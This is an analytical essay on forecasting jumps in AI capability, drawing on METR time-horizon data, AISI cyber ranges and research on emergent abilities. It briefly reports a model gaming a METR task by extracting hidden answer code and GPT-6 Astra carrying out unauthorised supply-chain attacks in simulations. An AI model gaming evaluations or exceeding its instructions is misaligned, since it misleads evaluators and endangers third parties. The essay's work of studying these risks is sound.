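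The four results cover many of the same models, so together they are weaker evidence than they appear. They also don't establish faster-than-exponential growth, because a single switch from one exponential rate to a higher one would produce all of them. An obvious candidate is the change in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. After such a switch, the doubling time would be constant again and growth would not lead to a finite-time singularity.

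METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against a singularity, but most of the models that shortened the doubling time were released after that period.

Repeating it with newer models would be hard. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* counts 26 models in METR's results file, and only those that set a record affect the trend in the longest horizon. Each horizon estimate is also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

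In May 2026, METR added its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. As of October 6, METR's page showed no update since May. The series had become hard to extend just before the largest jumps of the year.

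### What the newest models do to a forecast

One way to test a trend is to remove its latest points and see how far the forecast moves. The table below projects when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Each row uses a model's measured horizon and the doubling time METR estimated around then. The last row assumes Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours.

| Newest model included | Horizon | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a month of work |
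|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | about 1 hour | 7 months | June 2029 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 4.3 months | September 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 16 hours (assumed) | 4.3 months | June 2027 |

Without the models released after February 2025, the forecast is about two years later, mostly because the doubling time is different. Even with the doubling time fixed, the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon means the second date could fall anywhere from May 2027 to January 2028.

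A forecast of a singularity is much less stable. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time shrinks to zero in a straight line. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and at that pace it would have reached zero in June 2026. If we remove the February estimate, there is no trend in the doubling time and therefore no singularity at all. (The exercise is unfair to AISI, whose two estimates describe overlapping periods and were never meant for this.)

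Two models released after February, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they represented a new, faster trend.

AISI has found that how fast the best models appear to improve also depends on how much computing testers allow. If newer models make better use of long runs, a higher limit helps them more and steepens the curve. Lyptus Research allowed two million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, and found that the best models could complete cyber tasks of about three hours. AISI allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. Two groups could therefore measure the same models correctly and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

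### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route that the designers left for models to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

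| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

By the formula used earlier for warning signs, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even 78% would be a very large increase over Sol, which came out in July and failed every attempt, although Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

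The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who had already gained some access would.

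AISI did not foresee the result. It had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI has some of the best data on AI hacking in the world, and it had already revised its forecasts upwards several times that year. Its surprise is probably the best evidence that the timing of such jumps is hard to predict.

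### Whether partial scores rose first

Nobody could have watched partial scores on Zero Energy climb beforehand, because AISI tested all three models on a new network. Other tests show that Sol was some way along already. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave both Sol and GPT-6 Astra a set of problems on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

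| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra somewhat more than doubled Sol's score on the hard problems, which is a big improvement but not a change from never solving them to always solving them. On the elite problems, their scores did not visibly differ. The difficulty labels are rough, since Sol did slightly better on hard problems than on easy ones, but the same two models can look far apart or identical depending on the test.

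The Last Ones, an older AISI range with a longer record, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps form nine milestones, so that a failed attempt still earns a score. AISI researchers led by Linus Folkerts found that, with a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

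AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results with ten times as many tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the attack's 32 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Partial scores had been rising for well over a year before the first complete success.

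### How steady progress produces a jump

Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model has the same chance of completing each, and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is the reliability per step multiplied by itself ten times:

chance of finishing = p^10

| Reliability per step | Finishes ten steps | Average steps completed out of ten | Finishes 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
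| 80% | 11% | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 | 3% |
| 98% | 82% | 9.0 | 52% |

The success rate on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 82%, while the average number of steps completed climbs more steadily, from 3.6 to 9.0. The contrast is much greater with 32 steps, because a tester who records only passes and failures sees almost no successes until per-step reliability is well above 90%.

We can apply the same model to The Last Ones. If each of n steps has reliability p, the average number completed is

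p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p)

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, which implies a reliability of about 95.3% per step. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which implies about 97.6%, so its failure rate per step was roughly half that of Opus 4.6. If reliability were the same at every step, Opus 4.6 would be expected to finish 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview 46%. They actually finished none of ten and three of ten. These shortfalls could be chance, but the later steps may also be harder. Still, anyone who knew Opus 4.6's average could reasonably have forecast that a slightly better model would soon finish the attack.

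Real agents can also retry a failed step, which makes the change more abrupt. If a model completes 90% of steps at the first attempt and gets one independent retry per step, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Learning to notice and repair mistakes could therefore look like a sudden gain in hacking skill. This may be part of what happened on Zero Energy, where the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

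### Emergent abilities and signs inside training

Researchers were debating jumps in measured capability before AI agents were capable. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. For example, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero if only the exact answer counts. When they gave partial credit, the improvement was much less sudden.

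Their argument explains many sudden jumps in scores, but it is less reassuring about disasters. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may steal nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matches the harm. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if someone has chosen it before the jump and knows roughly what level is enough to cause harm.

Some jumps are also real changes in the model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks, each model either learned the skill well or hardly learned it at all. Making the models larger gradually raised the share that learned it. A developer who trains one model of each size would see a sudden jump at the first size where the model happened to learn the skill, even though the chance of learning it had been rising steadily. The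 chance of such a jump can be predicted, but measuring it takes many training runs, and the largest models are far too expensive to train repeatedly.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu looked for earlier signs within a single training run. They trained small models on simple calculations, where the error rate stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. During the flat period, the models tended to repeat the same output, and their internal representations of different inputs became almost identical. Meanwhile, the models' attention, which determines which parts of the input they use, slowly shifted towards the right parts. Adjusting the attention directly changed the length of the flat period, which suggests that the shift helps cause the drop.

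This is a real precursor in a controlled setting, but measuring the shift in attention required knowing where the model should attend, and therefore knowing the solution. Nobody has that knowledge for a skill such as breaking into a hardened network. The repeated outputs are easier to detect, and they also appear early in the training of larger language models. However, a model that never learned the task might well repeat itself too, so repetition would be a poor guide to when a jump is coming.

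### What separates a capability from a disaster

A correct forecast of capability is not enough to predict harm, because an AI-assisted attack also needs someone with access to the model and a reason to attack, and it has to get past the developer's safeguards and the target's defences.

Safeguards have improved along with capability. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59% chance of at least one success against Astra, so much depends on whether OpenAI detects the attacker's account before then.

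An AI model can carry out an attack that no person intended. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This makes a jump in capability more worrying, because a model may become both more able to do damage and more inclined to exceed its instructions.

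To see how much these conditions matter, suppose 1,000 people a year want to use AI to attack a company, 1% of them get usable help from a capable model, and defenders stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Change | Share with a cooperative model | Model's success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 11% | 0.06 |
| Capability jumps | 1% | 82% | 0.4 |
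| Access widens | 50% | 11% | 2.8 |
| Both | 50% | 82% | 20.5 |

The jump from 11% to 82% multiplies the number of successful attacks by about seven, and wider access multiplies it by 50. Access can widen suddenly, for instance when a developer publishes a capable model's weights, the files that let anyone run it without the developer's safeguards.

The lead time also depends on who has access. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, OpenAI published its safety documentation on November 17, and the public learned of the Zero Energy results on December 1. The public result came two weeks too late to warn people about the model's release. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had given a vaguer warning that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by, for example, planning and carrying out a new kind of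 attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

For models that anyone can download, the warning might come much earlier. AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the cyber skills that the best closed models had four to seven months before. If that gap held, companies would have several months after a jump in a closed model to repair their systems before the same ability became available without safeguards. AISI cautions that the gap may not hold for the latest jumps, because it measured the gap before any downloadable model had caught up with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.
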